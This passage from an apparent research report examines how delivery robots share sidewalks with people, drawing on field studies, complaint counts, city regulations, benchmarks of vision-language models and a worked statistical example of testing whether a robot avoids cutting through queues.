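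A better test would be to send a delivery robot, a human courier and a plain motorised cart down the same corridor and record where people look. If people showed the robot civil inattention, they would glance at it early and look away as it came near, as they do with the courier. They would also tend to look away if its head turned toward them while they were staring. If they were indifferent, they would look at it, like the cart, only long enough to judge its path, or stare if it was new to them.

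The researchers could separate indifference from nonperson treatment by putting up a sign on some days saying that a person was watching through the robot's camera. People who had thought of the robot as an object would have more reason to change their behaviour than people who had already assumed it could notice them. During a trial of delivery robots in Pittsburgh, a house painter told a colleague that the robots all had cameras and would "know if we touch it". His caution was about whoever might see the video, so it is not evidence that he respected the robot.

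The researchers would need to repeat the test after some months, once the novelty had worn off. For now, indifference seems the best explanation of most encounters with delivery robots in places that have had them for years. Civil inattention fits these encounters worst. A requirement that robots leave people enough room is meant to protect people, so it can be set before the answer is known.

### Helping and hindering

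In the second half of 2021, Pittsburgh let the company Kiwibot trial up to three small delivery robots at a time. For *Sharing the Sidewalk* (2023), Weinberg, Dwyer and colleagues observed the robots for 25 hours over 16 visits and interviewed eight pedestrians. They watched from café tables or walked around the neighbourhood, and avoided following a robot so that people wouldn't connect them with it. They were less noticeable than a camera crew would have been, but field notes can't be replayed like video.

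One woman found a robot with a front wheel stuck at the edge of the pavement. She inspected it for about a minute, spoke to it softly, lifted it free and patted it before she walked on, smiling. A man who came across another stuck robot posed his dog in front of it for a photograph and left the robot where it was. The robots gave no clear sign of what was wrong, so people had to work out whether the robots needed help.

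Anna Dobrosovestnova, Isabel Schwaninger and Astrid Weiss observed delivery robots in Tallinn for four days for a study published in 2022. Many robots got stuck in heavy snow, and some pedestrians dug them out or pushed them free. People often described the robots as cute on social media, and the researchers thought the robots' appearance encouraged help. But Weinberg and colleagues note that some commenters objected that passers-by were doing free work for a delivery company, and that stuck robots were blocking the pavement.

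The objection is a good one. Freeing a robot helps other pedestrians as well as the company, because it clears their way. But a company that can count on such help has less reason to send its own staff or to keep robots off the streets in bad weather. Weinberg and colleagues also describe an experiment in which people were more likely to help a stuck robot that asked aloud and kept trying to move. A company could use that result to make its robots easier to rescue, or to get more unpaid work out of the public.

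People hinder robots too, though not always on purpose. A mother and four children in Pittsburgh walked up to a robot, which stopped because they were close. They stayed because it had stopped, and all five stood around it, blocking the pavement for over a minute while the mother tried to get the children to move on. Another woman, whose two dogs were barking at a robot, stepped into the road to keep them away from it, and a cyclist had to swerve around her.

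Some people also attacked robots deliberately. The trial's records list 17 incidents involving members of the public, including seven people who kicked a robot and three who flipped one over or threw it into a skip. In England, Pelikan and colleagues saw a pedestrian pull a robot's antenna in passing, and another person interrupt their walk to press the button at a crossing for a robot. They argue that researchers have paid too much attention to helping and attacking, because both are much rarer than quietly moving aside. Their video doesn't provide the counts to prove this, but the claim fits everything else they describe.

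### Explaining what the robot is doing

Bystanders also try to explain robots to one another. In July 2022, Damien Rudaz and Christian Licoppe recorded 100 encounters between visitors and a talking Pepper robot in the hall of a Paris science museum, and another 100 in a laboratory there that was open to the public. *Playing the Robot's Advocate* (Rudaz and Licoppe, 2025) examines what happened when the robot said something odd and a bystander explained it to the person it was talking to.

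In one case, a man asked the robot for a joke and got no reply. The two people behind him explained that it hadn't finished its dance and that he was disturbing it. The robot then told him to say "stop dancing" if he wanted it to stop. When he did, it answered that it couldn't, because it wasn't dancing. Everybody laughed, and one of the bystanders treated the software failure as a joke at his expense, saying the robot was "trolling" him.

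In another case, the robot explained its name to a family. A girl laughed, and the robot said "Excuse me?", which its software produced whenever it heard sounds without recognisable words. She protested that she hadn't said anything. The adults turned this speech-recognition error into a lesson in manners by telling her that the robot had introduced itself and that she should do the same. She then told it her name.

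Rudaz and Licoppe conclude that it is misleading to call such a robot social before anyone has met it, because the people around it do much to make it seem social. These visitors had chosen to interact with the robot and were enjoying themselves, so the finding may not apply to a pavement at rush hour. But it suggests that a designer who tests a robot with cheerful groups will overestimate how well strangers understand it.

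People in Pittsburgh had less information about the robot. The Kiwibot's screen showed eye-like shapes and a few words such as "Autonomous" and "Thank You". Anyone who wanted to know more had to stand over the robot while it was still and scan a code on top of it. Weinberg and colleagues never saw anybody do so. People told each other what they had heard. One of three women at a bus stop said that the robot carried pizza, and a painter had heard that it delivered post.

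Goffman thought that people expect to understand roughly what others around them are doing, and comments from people in Pittsburgh suggest that they expect this of machines too. A builder there complained that he had watched a robot go up and down the street all day without making a delivery. He was very likely right, since residents placed only nine orders during the trial, and Kiwibot sent its robots out on 1,400 simulated deliveries to create more encounters with pedestrians.

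## Complaints, incidents and city rules

Field researchers watch whoever happens to walk past a robot. Cities and newspapers hear mostly from people who are annoyed or hurt, or who have filmed something strange, and people rarely report a robot that passed without trouble.

### Counting complaints

About 100 delivery robots operate in Chicago, all from Serve and Coco, according to GRASP Lab's *Delivery robots still learning from ‘edge cases,’ scientists say*. In December 2025 the city added a category for them to 311, its service for non-emergency complaints. Josh Robertson, a resident, had already started a petition asking the city to pause the robots and provide more safety data. It had 2,500 signatures when ABC7 Chicago published *Thousands sign petition to pause robot deliveries after alleged crashes, obstructions*. Robertson later added a field to the petition for describing incidents.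 By February 2026 he had seen about 850 reports of collisions, injuries and blocked sidewalks, according to an article reposted on longform.social.

That number means little without the number of encounters. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the 100 robots passes 200 people a day. Over 100 days, that makes two million encounters, and 850 reports would be about one in 2,350. But if only one in a hundred people with a bad encounter filled in the form, there were 85,000 bad encounters, or about 4%. The form was also attached to a petition against the robots, so people who like them were unlikely to use it. Several people may also have reported the same event.

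Surveys have a similar weakness when people choose whether to answer. In early 2026, Alderman Daniel La Spata held a public meeting with both companies about expanding in Chicago's 1st Ward. His office then circulated an online survey, which got roughly 500 responses, according to Futurism's *You've Been Served*. The 1st Ward Newsletter's *Delivery Robots in the 1st Ward* (2026) reported that 83.7% of respondents strongly disagreed with further expansion. A Chicago ward has about 55,000 residents, so only around 1% answered. The survey shows that some 400 people objected strongly, but not what the rest of the ward thinks. La Spata still barred both companies from expanding, though he let Coco keep a small area it already served.

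Formal lists of incidents are skewed towards damaging or spectacular events. The AI Incident Database's entries for the company Serve Robotics include a robot that rolled through a taped-off crime scene, a collision with a Waymo car and a crash into a glass bus shelter. A robot that interrupted two people's conversation would probably not be listed.

The companies have video from their robots and could probably supply better figures, but they also have a reason to publish only the flattering ones. Independent observers can also count uneventful encounters. For *Robots Among Us* (2022), students in San José watched delivery robots from a distance for nine hours downtown and three in a shopping mall. They recorded close calls and attempts to block a robot, as well as how often a robot moved around people.

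### What people film

Yu, Hoggenmüller and colleagues (2024) used TikTok as the source of evidence for *Understanding the Interaction between Delivery Robots and Other Road and Sidewalk Users*. In November 2022 they searched for videos of delivery robots, adding the words "lost" or "why". They found 612 and kept 117 after removing duplicates, advertisements, staged scenes and other unsuitable videos. They also analysed 2,067 comments.

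The search words favoured robots that were in trouble or doing something odd, so the counts describe what people post about robots, not what usually happens on a sidewalk. People most often slowed down or stopped to look at the robot, with 59 instances. They changed their path to make way for it 20 times and stopped for it eight times. Passers-by helped in 13 of the 14 cases where a robot couldn't continue on its own.

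Some of these people were performing for a camera. Five of the seven who pushed a stuck robot and eight of the ten who greeted one were filming it themselves. Someone who walks past a stuck robot probably doesn't post a video about it, so the 13 helpers are not evidence that nearly everyone helps.

In one of the videos, three pedestrians were chatting when a robot came toward them. They scattered, stopped talking and watched the robot. This shows that a robot can break up a conversation without touching anyone, and it is relevant to a norm that experiments with robots have not tested.

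The TikTok comments were much friendlier than the replies to the Chicago survey. Of the 173 comments that took a view on having robots around, 119 were positive, and 204 of 207 comments on helping robots were supportive. But TikTok viewers don't have to walk past the robots they are watching, and many had never seen one before. Residents of the 1st Ward were deciding whether to have more of them outside their homes. The two results are compatible, because people can enjoy watching robots on a phone and still find them a nuisance on the way to work.

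### Four encounters

On 12 September 2025, Mark Chaney, who has cerebral palsy, was riding his mobility scooter in West Hollywood when he came up behind a Serve robot. Disability Scoop's *A Delivery Robot Collided With A Man With Cerebral Palsy* (2025) describes his video, in which the robot repeatedly swerved into his path, then braked as he accelerated to get around it, and he ran into it. Fox Business' *Man with cerebral palsy films delivery robot colliding with mobility scooter* reports that he told the news agency Storyful the robot had also backed into him.

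Serve explained that a system meant to predict what pedestrians will do and yield to them "instead caused the robot to impede their way". Because somebody was close, the robot then came to a full stop, which the company considers its fail-safe state. Chaney and the robot never reached what Goffman called the establishment point, and Chaney, who was on a scooter, couldn't twist aside at the last moment as a walker can. Stopping may be safest for someone in front of the robot but still dangerous for someone already overtaking it.

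Chaney said the robot's movements "seemed really intentional", which may have made them more upsetting. But neither the collision nor the damage he reported to his scooter depended on what he thought of the robot, so the norm of making one's course clear and sticking to it protects him either way.

Other people's view of the robot did affect Chaney afterwards. The video had more than 26 million views within two weeks, and he received death threats. A comment siding with the robot got more than 2,900 likes under a local television station's post, while a comment on Chaney's own account objecting to companies using public sidewalks for profit got more than 7,300. Either page alone would have given a misleading picture of public opinion.

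A woman out for a run in Chicago's Lincoln Park filmed a group of Coco robots blocking the sidewalk. ABC7 Los Angeles' *Delivery robots clog up Chicago sidewalk after 'deployment error'* (2026) dates the incident to Monday, 31 August 2026, and the video spread in early September. Coco blamed a deployment error that made several robots change route at once as they left their station for the day. In a statement included in ABC7 Chicago's *Delivery robots clog Chicago sidewalk* (2026), the company apologised and said that the robots were moving normally again within minutes, and that it had fixed the routing problem and added safeguards.

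The robots took up more than their share of a public space, which Goffman called obtrusion. This is true whether the runner saw them as social actors or as boxes, because a row of abandoned shopping trolleys would also have blocked her. The case also shows a weakness in testing robots one at a time. Each robot might have passed a test of how it behaves around pedestrians, because the trouble came from sending so many to the same place.

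Anthony Jonas, also in Chicago, stumbled over a robot, hit his eyelid on its visibility flag and needed stitches (Robotics and Automation News, 2025). His account leaves unclear whether the robot moved into his way or he failed to notice it, so it is hard to say who broke a norm. A flag at eye level is a hazard to anyone who falls on it, however they perceive the robot.

In October 2026, Carolyn Marvin, a 78-year-old retired professor of communications, stood in front of an Avride delivery robot in central Philadelphia and refused to move when police told her to. They arrested her for disorderly conduct, a charge she planned to contest, according to Wilkins (2026), in *78-Year-Old Woman Hauled Off In Handcuffs After Blocking Delivery Robot*. She had blocked other robots before because she believed they were taking delivery workers' jobs.

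Between two people, deliberately standing in someone's way is a clear breach. How Marvin saw the robot matters because she was protesting against the company behind it and would presumably have let a human courier through. It is also unclear whether a robot has any claim to pass that a person must respect. The customer waiting for the delivery has an interest in the robot getting through, but someone who stands still on a sidewalk ordinarily doesn't have to give a reason, and others walk around them.

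### The effect on disabled pedestrians

Chaney's collision was unusual mainly because so many people saw it. In one of the TikTok videos, an elderly woman on a mobility scooter has to stop and find a way around a robot, while a man nearby steps into the road. One commenter asked, "Can she not give way?" Two others thought the robot should have given way to her. Yu and colleagues also cite a case that Bennett and colleagues documented, in which a person with impaired mobility panicked when a robot stopped and blocked them at a crossing.

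Robots get through busy places partly because people step aside for them, which is a problem for anyone who can't move quickly or leave the kerb. If disabled people avoid routes with many robots, they will also have fewer encounters to complain about. The Canadian magazine Policy Options noted that Canadian cities had seen only a few incidents with a small number of robots, but argued that wider use could turn these into a larger problem and that cities should do more research and plan inclusively first.

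Disabled people may also benefit. In earlier interviews about Starship's robots, Schneider and her colleagues found that delivery gave some disabled people easier access to food. Coco has partnered with BlindSquare, a navigation app for blind people. Coco's chief executive, Zach Rash, told Fortune (2026) that the walking directions the company developed for its robots are probably the best for most people too, especially those who are blind or use a wheelchair.

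This is plausible, since a missing kerb ramp is a problem for anything on wheels. But the company could share its maps without putting another robot in a blind person's path. The benefits and harms also fall on different people, so making it easier for one person to order dinner does not compensate another when a robot stops in front of their wheelchair.

### Norms that are already law

Cities have had to turn some of these norms into rules, and Washington, D.C. has spelled them out more fully than most. D.C. Council's *Operation of a personal delivery device* gives a delivery robot the same rights of way and obligations as a pedestrian, except that it must yield to traffic. The robot also must not "unreasonably interfere with traffic". The D.C. Council defines traffic to include pedestrians, cyclists, animals and motor vehicles, and counts wheelchair users as pedestrians, so the robot must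 yield to almost everyone despite nominally having a pedestrian's right of way.

Drivers may not know this rule, and if they don't, it won't settle who goes first. In one of the TikTok videos, a robot waited at a crossing without traffic lights, and three of five drivers stopped to let it cross.

Washington's rules were stricter during its pilot in 2016 and 2017. The D.C. Council at the time defined a delivery robot as a device capable of identifying and yielding to pedestrians. The council's *Personal delivery device operation* required robots to weigh less than 50 pounds (23 kilograms) without cargo, stay out of the central business district and "not interfere" with people walking or cycling. The weight limit is now 90 pounds (41 kilograms), the section on operation no longer excludes the business district, and robots break the law only if they interfere "unreasonably". That qualifier makes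 the rule more realistic, since any object on a sidewalk interferes with somebody, but also much harder to test.

The speed limit is still 10 miles an hour (16 kilometres an hour), more than three times walking pace. In the hallway experiment by Jafari and colleagues, people were already less comfortable with a robot at twice walking pace. Serve and Coco say their robots in Chicago slow down near pedestrians and can't exceed 5 miles an hour.

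FindLaw's *Operation of a personal delivery device* gives Washington's rule for breakdowns. If a robot fails and its operator can't take control, it must stop somewhere off the roadway, and the owner must remove it promptly. This keeps broken robots away from cars, but the nearest place off the roadway is often the sidewalk. A robot could comply by stopping where a wheelchair user needs to pass, and she couldn't tell from "promptly" how long she would have to wait.

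San Francisco limited the number of robots instead of relying on how they behave. A December 2017 ordinance from the Board of Supervisors allowed them on sidewalks only for research and testing. San Francisco Public Works' *Autonomous Delivery Devices* sets a limit of three robots for each permit holder and nine in the whole city, with permits lasting no more than 180 days before any extension. In its application form, *Autonomous Delivery Device (ADD) on Sidewalks* (2025), the department asks companies to map the width of every sidewalk on their route. With so few robots, a pile-up like the one in Lincoln Park could hardly happen. But a cap keeps out well-behaved robots too, and it gives a company no reason to improve the ones it has.

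Chicago chose a pilot with permits and limited zones. When the city introduced it, the transport commissioner wanted to know whether robots could replace car trips "without inconveniencing other sidewalk users", according to City of Chicago's *Personal Delivery Device (PDD) Pilot Program Introduced to City Council* (2022). This aim is broader than preventing obstruction, because it also covers people who have to step aside. The city would have to count those people to find out whether the pilot has met the aim, and it can't get that count from 311 complaints. Companies must report injuries, but those reports leave out nearly all inconvenience. The pilot can't continue past May 2027 without the city council's approval, so the council will have to decide with whatever evidence exists by then.

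Smaller places have added their own rules. The city of Auburn, in the United States, lists sidewalks less than five feet (1.5 metres) wide among the places where robots are restricted, and keeps robots out of school zones while children are present. It gives failure to yield to pedestrians as an example of endangering people. A minimum width is easy to measure, and it especially helps people who can't squeeze past a robot.

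### An unfinished international standard

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) has been developing the ISO 4448 series for mobile robots in public areas. The only relevant part published so far is the first, *Intelligent transport systems* (2024), a technical report that gives an overview of how such robots might share kerbs and paths with people and other vehicles. A technical report only provides information, so a robot can't pass or fail it.

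The third part covers how a robot anticipates risks at medium distance during a trip. It became an approved project in May 2026, and ISO says a working group has prepared a draft. The seventh part would be more relevant here because it concerns how robots behave on human pathways, but ISO listed it only as a proposal in May 2024.

The eighth part was originally called "Social communication by automated devices on footways". ISO abandoned that proposal in April 2024 and days later registered a new one about signals from robots to humans. The new title suggests a narrower subject, such as lights and sounds, though the work could still include how a robot shows that it is giving way. A city that wants rules for these matters now has to write them itself.

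### Queues, groups, gaze and standing still

The city rules deal mainly with passage and obstruction, and they treat people on a sidewalk as individuals trying to get somewhere. The table compares these rules with the norms people follow with one another.

| Norm among people | Closest rule | What the rule leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Share the work of passing | Robots must yield to pedestrians in Washington and Auburn | Whether a robot has yielded if people moved first |
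| Don't block the way | Washington bans unreasonable interference, and Auburn restricts narrow sidewalks | How long a robot may stop, and how many may stop together |
| Keep to the order of a queue | Washington's ban on unreasonable interference might apply | Whether taking someone's turn counts as interference |
| Go around people who are together | The robot must yield to each of them | Whether it may drive through the space between them |
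| Look away after a glance | Washington's section on operation has no rule on gaze or cameras | What a robot may record, and what its eyes may suggest |
| Respect the spot where someone stands | The robot must yield | Whether the person ever has to move |

The duty to yield has a serious gap because it applies only when a person and a robot need the same space at the same time, and people often move before that happens. If a robot drives straight at three friends and they scatter, it may never fail to yield, and an inspector who looked only for violations would find none. To catch this, a rule would have to cover what the robot does before anyone steps aside.

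Washington's wording can be read to cover some disruptions of queues. A person standing in line is a pedestrian, and pedestrians are part of traffic, so a regulator could reasonably decide that a robot which splits a bus queue interferes with traffic. The wording fits less well if the robot merely takes a place near the front, because the people behind it lose a turn but can still walk wherever they like.

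Cameras and gaze need separate rules because a robot can breach someone's privacy without getting in their way. In *To Smile or Not to Smile?* (Schneider, Billah and Fitter), 100 online participants watched videos of either a plain Starship robot or Dax, a robot with a movable head and animated eyes. They rated Dax as warmer and more competent, but its visible head camera made them more worried about stored data. A robot without a head may also have cameras, so a privacy rule based on people's worries would protect them least from cameras they don't notice.

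The claim to a spot is the hardest to put into law. Someone waiting for a friend, looking into a shop window or resting a bad leg has as much right to the sidewalk as someone walking along it. A rule about yielding settles who goes first, which works when both the person and the robot are moving. When the person intends to stay, the robot has to go around or wait, and on a narrow sidewalk it may block somebody else either way.

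## Writing and testing requirements

City rules mostly don't specify how a robot should behave around queues and conversations, and the relevant parts of ISO 4448 are unfinished. For now, the engineers who test a robot largely decide what counts as good conduct, because they choose what to measure. Most of their measures come from navigation research, where the basic problem is to get a robot to its destination without hitting anything.

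### The usual measures

*Principles and Guidelines for Evaluating Social Robot Navigation Algorithms* (Francis, Pérez-D'Arpino and colleagues, 2023) is a guide to testing written after a symposium of university and industry researchers. It says a robot should reach its goals without making things worse for the people around it. Its eight principles are safety, comfort, legibility (moving so that others can tell where the robot is going), politeness, following social norms, understanding others, taking the initiative and suiting the context. Context determines how much the other principles count. For example, a robot rushing an emergency drug to a doctor can be less polite than one delivering the post.

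These principles easily cover queues and conversations, but the measures testers use to apply them mostly don't. The table gives the usual measures and an example of what each can miss.

| Measure | What the tester records | What a good score can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Success | Whether the robot reaches its goal, and how fast | It got there by driving through a queue |
| Collisions | Contacts with people, walls or other robots | Three friends scattered before it could touch them |
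| Minimum distance | The closest the robot comes to anyone | It stopped at the head of a queue, a metre from everybody |
| Intrusion into personal space | How much of the trip the robot spends within a set distance of someone, such as half a metre | It crossed a wide gap between two people who were talking |
| Jerk | How abruptly the robot's acceleration changes | It rolled smoothly to a halt in front of a painting that somebody was looking at |
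| Questionnaires | How safe, comfortable or polite people found the robot | The people who answered weren't the ones whose turn or view it took |

Apart from questionnaires, these measures treat people as separate points on a floor plan, if they include people at all. They therefore leave out the space between two people and what those people are using it for. Francis and colleagues also recommend measuring aggregated time, which is how long a group of cooperating people and robots takes to reach its goals. This would include some of the delay a robot causes pedestrians, but it wouldn't detect a robot interrupting a conversation between two people who aren't going anywhere.

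Many researchers at the symposium considered questionnaires the best measure of social behaviour. Testers can use them to ask about anything, including whether someone lost their turn. But questionnaires are expensive and hard to repeat, long ones get less reliable answers, and asking questions during an encounter changes it.

The choice of people to test with affects the other measures too. Some participants at the symposium described robots that had reliably avoided collisions around their developers and then hit visitors. The developers had probably learned to keep out of the way without realising it, and so mistook their own accommodation work for the robots' ability to avoid collisions.

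To make tests comparable, Francis and colleagues propose a "scenario card" that describes the layout, the robot's task, what the people are supposed to do and how to score the result. Their examples include meeting head-on, overtaking, blind corners, doorways, joining a group and crossing a crowd. None involves a queue or a person looking into a shop window, though the list is not meant to be complete and the card would suit a queue well. They point out that a robot needs to know whether two people are talking before it can pass between them politely, but their recommended calculations don't capture this.

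Of the nine benchmarks compared, only a protocol developed by Google's robotics researchers fully based its evaluation on data from people. A later survey, *Vision-Language Models for Deployable Social Robot Navigation* (2026), found that benchmarks still focused on navigation outcomes and listed the Google protocol among the few real-world tests to use human ratings.

### Measuring the space between people

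Fang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *From Obstacles to Etiquette*, came closer to measuring the space that a queue or a group claims. They tested Spot, a four-legged robot, in three scenes where people queued at a vending machine, talked as they walked or took photographs of each other. They defined the area between these people as a "social zone" and recorded how long the robot spent in it and how much of it the robot's body covered. In a fourth scene, a person cleaned a glass wall from a ladder, and the zone was a square 1.8 metres on each side, to allow for a fall.

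The researchers compared six ways of steering the robot. Their own system worked out several collision-free paths, drew them on the camera image and had a vision-language model (an AI model that handles both images and text) choose the most considerate one. With this system, the robot never entered a social zone.

The results for the other methods show why the zone is worth measuring. With three of them, the robot never came within 25 centimetres of the person on the ladder but spent an average of 8 to 12 seconds inside the square. At the vending machine, a robot using a method designed to predict how groups move spent about 20 seconds of a 47-second trip in the queue's zone, but only about five seconds within 25 centimetres of somebody. A tester who measured only personal space would have missed most of that intrusion.

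Time in the zone can also mislead, because a robot that never arrives may intrude very little. One method kept turning right near the queue until it got stuck in front of an obstacle. Testers therefore need to report intrusion and success together. The measure also doesn't show what people did, such as whether anyone stepped back or stopped talking. Fang and colleagues ran each method only three times per scene, with people who stood or walked where they were told. They acknowledge that their model uses only the current camera image, so it can miss the part of a long queue outside the image.

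### Testing whether a model recognises a norm

If a vision-language model helps steer a robot, researchers can test its judgement without the robot. *EgoNormia* (Rezaei, Fu and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,853 multiple-choice questions about short videos filmed from a participant's point of view. A model had to choose the most appropriate of five actions and the best reason for it. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, got both right 53.7% of the time, compared with 92.4% for people. In a sample of 100 questions, the researchers attributed more than 70% of the errors to poor reasoning about norms and less than a quarter to misperceiving the scene. The questions cover seven kinds of norm, including politeness, privacy and personal space, but there are no separate categories for turns or groups.

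*SocialNav-SUB* (Munje, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tested models with 4,968 questions about 60 scenes that robots had recorded on a university campus. The questions covered where pedestrians were, how they moved and whether they and the robot were affecting each other. At least five people answered the questions for each scene, and a model's score was the average share of those people who gave the same answer as the model. The best model, o4-mini, scored 0.62. A simple program that applied handwritten rules to the pedestrians' positions scored 0.64, and the average person scored 0.60. Always choosing the most popular human answer would have scored 0.74. The social questions were only about pedestrians and the robot, so a model could do well on them without knowing which pedestrians were together.

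These scores are for models from 2025 or earlier, so they are weak evidence about the best models now. Choosing a good answer is also easier than acting on it when nobody has mentioned a norm. *NormAct* (Zhao, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested models in 550 simulated scenes, 50 for each of 11 tasks, including waiting in a queue. In every scene, the model could reach its goal with or without breaking a norm that the instructions didn't mention. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro reached the goal in 67.4% of trials but kept the norm in only 24.7%. When the researchers stated the norm, the models kept it in 63.8% of trials, but they both kept it and reached the goal in only 50.6%.

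Zhao and colleagues then tested Gemini 3 Pro with other kinds of help. Without help, it followed the norm in 21.6% of scenes. Giving it five general norms retrieved from a large database raised this only to 24.5%. Describing the relevant people and objects, without stating any rule, raised it to 67.1%, close to the 70.4% it reached when given the rule. The model could apparently work out the right conduct once it was given the relevant parts of the scene. A requirement that describes what a queue looks like may therefore help a robot more than a general instruction to be polite.

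The scoring in *NormAct* is a good model for physical tests. Separate programs check the goal and the norm, and a breach along the way counts even if the robot reaches the goal. But the simulation leaves out sensor errors and the details of movement. A model can correctly plan to wait in line, and the robot can still stop where it splits the line.

### Proposals that start from sociology

Garcia and colleagues have turned civil inattention, an account of human conduct, into a sequence of steps for a robot, though they have not yet tested the design. The robot would glance at a person, judge from the position of their head whether they had looked back, and then either look away and drive on normally or slow down and leave more room.

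The extra caution is probably the most useful part, because it protects an inattentive pedestrian whatever they think of the robot's eyes. This protection depends on detecting the pedestrian's gaze correctly. If the robot misses a returned look, it keeps looking at someone who has already acknowledged it, which is awkward. If it detects a look that never happened, it drives at normal speed toward someone who may not have seen it. The second error is more dangerous, so a requirement should set a stricter limit for it. Garcia and colleagues note that the robot's normal driving must be safe in any case.

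Garcia and colleagues also plan to measure how far people stray from the path they would have taken without the robot, and how often and for how long they stop suddenly. This would reveal accommodation work that the usual measures miss. The design is for one person at a time. With several people nearby, the robot could look at the one whose path it is most likely to cross, but they say this needs more research.

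*Towards socially-competent and culturally-adaptive artificial agents* (Bassetti, Blanzieri and colleagues, 2023) focuses more on what happens after something goes wrong. It distinguishes the functional order of an encounter, which is about getting a task done, from its expressive order, which is about respect and how people appear to one another. In its example, a customer in a bar drops a box of sugar and apologises for being clumsy. A robot bartender that handled only the task would ask for the money, while a more competent one would first say that everyone has days like that.

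Bassetti and colleagues classify disruptions in interaction and match them with ways to recover, which they think designers could build into a robot. Their paper is theoretical, and its main example is a conversation, so it can't show whether an apology from a passing delivery robot would help. But it suggests that a robot that has blocked somebody may have to do more than get out of the way. They also argue that a robot should adapt to the occasion and the local culture. They consider it impractical and unethical to adapt to a person's supposed cultural traits instead. The conditions in a requirement should therefore name places and activities rather than kinds of people.

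*Making Sense of Public Space for Robot Design*, by Pelikan, Mutlu and Reeves, describes four characteristics of public places that can help find those conditions: how well a robot fits the local culture, the physical environment, the activities there, and how people relate to one another and to the robot. Activities are the easiest to overlook because they change with the hour. Self-driving buses near a school, for example, kept blocking the road while parents were dropping off their children, until the operators moved the start of service to after the morning rush. On a campus, students set up an information booth in the lane marked for the buses. Tests run only on quiet afternoons would have missed both problems.

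### From a norm to a requirement

These measures and proposals can be combined into a seven-part procedure. The table illustrates it with invented figures for a robot waiting for a lift.

| Part | What to decide | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Norm | What people do for one another | People waiting for a lift leave room for passengers to get out |
| Ground | Whether the norm rests on expectation, protection or coordination | Protection, because a blocked passenger loses time whatever they think of the robot |
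| Breach | What an observer could see and count | Part of the robot is in front of the doors when they open |
| Conditions | Where the requirement applies, and any exceptions | Lobbies with free floor beside the doors |
| Threshold | How many breaches are acceptable | Fewer than one in 100 lift arrivals |
| Test | Who sets up what, how many times, and who scores it | 300 arrivals with different numbers of passengers, scored from video |
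| Repair | What the robot must do after a breach | Clear the doorway within two seconds and board last |

The reason for a norm determines what else to measure. If the norm protects people, the tester should record how much time and how many turns people lose, and how many people have to move. If the norm helps people coordinate with the robot, the tester should check whether they can predict where the robot will go. If the norm rests on expectation, the tester has to ask people what they expect, and ask again every year or so.

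The tester shouldn't rely on the robot's own log to find breaches. A robot that fails to recognise a queue will drive through it and log only that it passed some pedestrians. An observer has to watch the encounter or film it with a separate camera.

Somebody has to decide how much inconvenience a delivery is worth, because experiments alone cannot determine the threshold. Data on how often a human courier gets in people's way can provide a useful comparison. An operator benefits from a lenient threshold, so a city or a building's managers should make the decision, preferably after consulting the people who use the space.

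### A worked example: the queue

The requirement "do not pass between members of a queue" is an example. The figures here are also illustrative, except for the statistics, which follow from the size of the test.

People are expected to go around a queue when they can, or to ask before cutting across it. This norm mainly protects the people in the queue. A robot that crosses a queue doesn't take anyone's turn, but people may have to step back, and the gap it leaves can make it unclear who is still in line.

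For scoring, a queue is a chain of at least three people. The first stands within two metres of a counter, door or machine that serves people one at a time. Everyone else stands within 1.5 metres of the person ahead and faces within 45 degrees of that person's direction. The tester measures distances from the nearest edge of a body, wheelchair or pram, because measuring from centre to centre could exclude a wheelchair user from the queue. The chain must last at least five seconds, so that three people walking past a till in single file don't count.

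The definition is for the tester, and the robot can recognise queues in any way that works. In a staged test, the tester knows who is queuing because she has asked them to. On a real street, observers can use the definition to find likely queues on video, and a colleague can ask people there whether they were waiting. Their answers would correct some mistakes, such as leaving out a woman who has turned round to talk to the man behind her.

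A breach occurs if any part of the robot, including an arm or its load, crosses the straight line between two neighbours in the queue. It also occurs if the robot comes within half a metre of that line and someone steps aside to let it through. Without this second condition, a robot could make people open a path, as one did at the airport café, then turn away and still pass the test.

The tester also counts how many people the robot displaces, because a robot that never crosses a queue could still make many people move by driving too close to it. A person counts as displaced if they move more than 30 centimetres while the robot is within two metres and the queue isn't advancing. People shift about in queues anyway, so the tester films similar queues for the same length of time without a robot. Suppose 45 people move during 300 encounters with the robot and 30 move in the comparison. The robot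 accounts for about 15 of the 45, or one person in every 20 encounters. Sending a human courier along the same route would show whether this rate is unusual.

The requirement applies wherever the robot has a clear way around the queue. A separate requirement should cover queues that fill the whole corridor, where the robot should wait or ask to get through. Driving through isn't a breach if people in the queue invited the robot to and it hadn't pressed toward them first. The test should include short and long queues, bends, poor light, people on their phones, wheelchair users and people with white canes. It should also include rows of people who aren't queuing, such as an audience watching a street musician, to check whether the robot can tell them from queues or avoids every row of people and gets stuck.

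A robot that gets through 300 encounters without a breach could still have been lucky. If its true breach rate is *p* and the encounters are independent, the probability of 300 clean encounters is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. For a rate of 1%, this is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%, and for higher rates it is even lower. The tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than about 1%. For any large number *n* of clean encounters, the 95% upper limit on the rate is roughly 3/*n*.

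With one breach in 300 encounters, the limit rises to about 1.6%. To allow one breach and still show a rate below 1%, the tester would need 473 encounters. She has to choose the number of encounters and the pass mark in advance. A robot with a 1% breach rate would get a clean run of 300 about once in every 20 attempts, so a company allowed to repeat the test until it got one would eventually pass.

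By the same calculation, three runs without a breach, the number that Fang and colleagues' system had at the vending machine, are compatible with a breach rate of up to 63%. Even a 1% rate may be too high for a large fleet, because 100 robots that each passed 20 queues a day could split 20 queues daily. Showing that the rate was below 0.1% would take about 3,000 encounters without a breach.

Independence is the hardest condition to meet. If the tester sets up ten queues and sends the robot past each of them 30 times, it may do almost the same thing every time. In the worst case, she has only ten independent results, which can show only that the rate is no higher than 26%. She should change the people, layout and approach for each encounter, choosing them at random from the conditions the requirement covers. She should also repeat the test after any software update that could affect how the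 robot moves around people.

An overall rate can also hide a serious problem for a small group. If only 15 of the 300 queues include a wheelchair user, finding no breaches in those 15 is still compatible with a breach rate of up to 18% for such queues. A requirement meant to protect wheelchair users therefore needs to be tested in enough encounters with them to support a separate result.

After a breach, the robot must leave the queue by the shortest clear route within three seconds, without stopping between two people unless it has to avoid hitting someone. It then plays a brief apology, and the operator records the event. The apology is the least certain part, since some people may find a recorded "sorry" more irritating than silence, and testers could compare the two. A robot that works well will rarely split a queue, so testers would have to start some trials with the robot already in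 the gap to see how it recovers.

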